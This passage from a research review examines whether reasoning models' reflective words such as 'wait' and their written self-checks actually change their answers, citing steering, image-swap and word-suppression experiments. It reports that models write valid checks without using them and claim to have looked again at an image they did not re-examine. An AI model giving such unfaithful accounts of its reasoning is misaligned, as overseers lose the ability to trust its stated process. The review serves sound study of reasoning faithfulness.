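Another experiment suggests that the models could have used some of the checks they didn't use. Zhao and colleagues took low-scoring checks and corrupted the steps before them until the model answered wrongly, even though the check still pointed to the right answer. During the check, they then shifted the model's activations along a direction that separates influential steps from decorative ones. At the best layer, this restored the right answer in 52% of cases. This result is some of the clearest evidence that a model can write out a valid check without using it.

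However, the test forces an answer immediately after the check, so it misses any effect the check would have had through the text the model wrote next. A "wait" that prompts the model to try another method might not change the forced answer until that method produces a result. Forced answers can also be poor predictors of final answers, as the experiment with planted wrong values showed.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this more directly by swapping the image a model was reasoning about and checking whether the model noticed when it claimed to look again. Models failed this test even when the swap came at a reflection they had produced on their own. Those models wrote reflective phrases in 87% to 97% of responses, so a model's claim to have looked again is poor evidence that it did.

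### Did the word do the work?

Even when a model's belief changes near a "wait", the word may not have caused the change. The model might have reached the new answer anyway, or the reasoning that followed the word might have changed its belief. Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational. To attribute the change to the word, they would need to know how often similar changes follow passages that begin with "so" or "therefore".

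The choice of reflection word seems to matter little. In *Believe Your Model* (2026), researchers inserted one wherever the confidence of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell sharply. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.1% with "wait", 66.8% with "Hmm" and 66.9% with "Alternatively". The comparison doesn't include traces without an insertion, so it can't show whether any of the words helped.

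Hwang and colleagues found that R1-32B gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in wrong traces and 15.4% in right ones. Yet suppressing "wait" and other words typical of wrong traces, a more direct test of their effect, lowered the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 81.0% to 77.3%. Suppressing words typical of right traces, such as "therefore", lowered it only to 80.2%. A word can be more common in wrong traces and still be useful, if the model writes it when something has gone wrong.

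For s1.1-32B, suppressing the words typical of wrong traces raised accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. This fits the finding that the probability of the right answer seldom rose much after the model wrote "wait". The suppressed words also included ordinary words like "in" and "if", so the experiment can't isolate the effect of "wait".

Reflection words may also influence which solutions a model explores. When Yu and colleagues blocked these words, the share of AIME 2024 problems that their 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 48.1% to 58.8%, a gain of about three of the 30 problems. The gain on single attempts was much smaller. They conclude that the words mainly change how the model samples its lines of reasoning, not its underlying ability.
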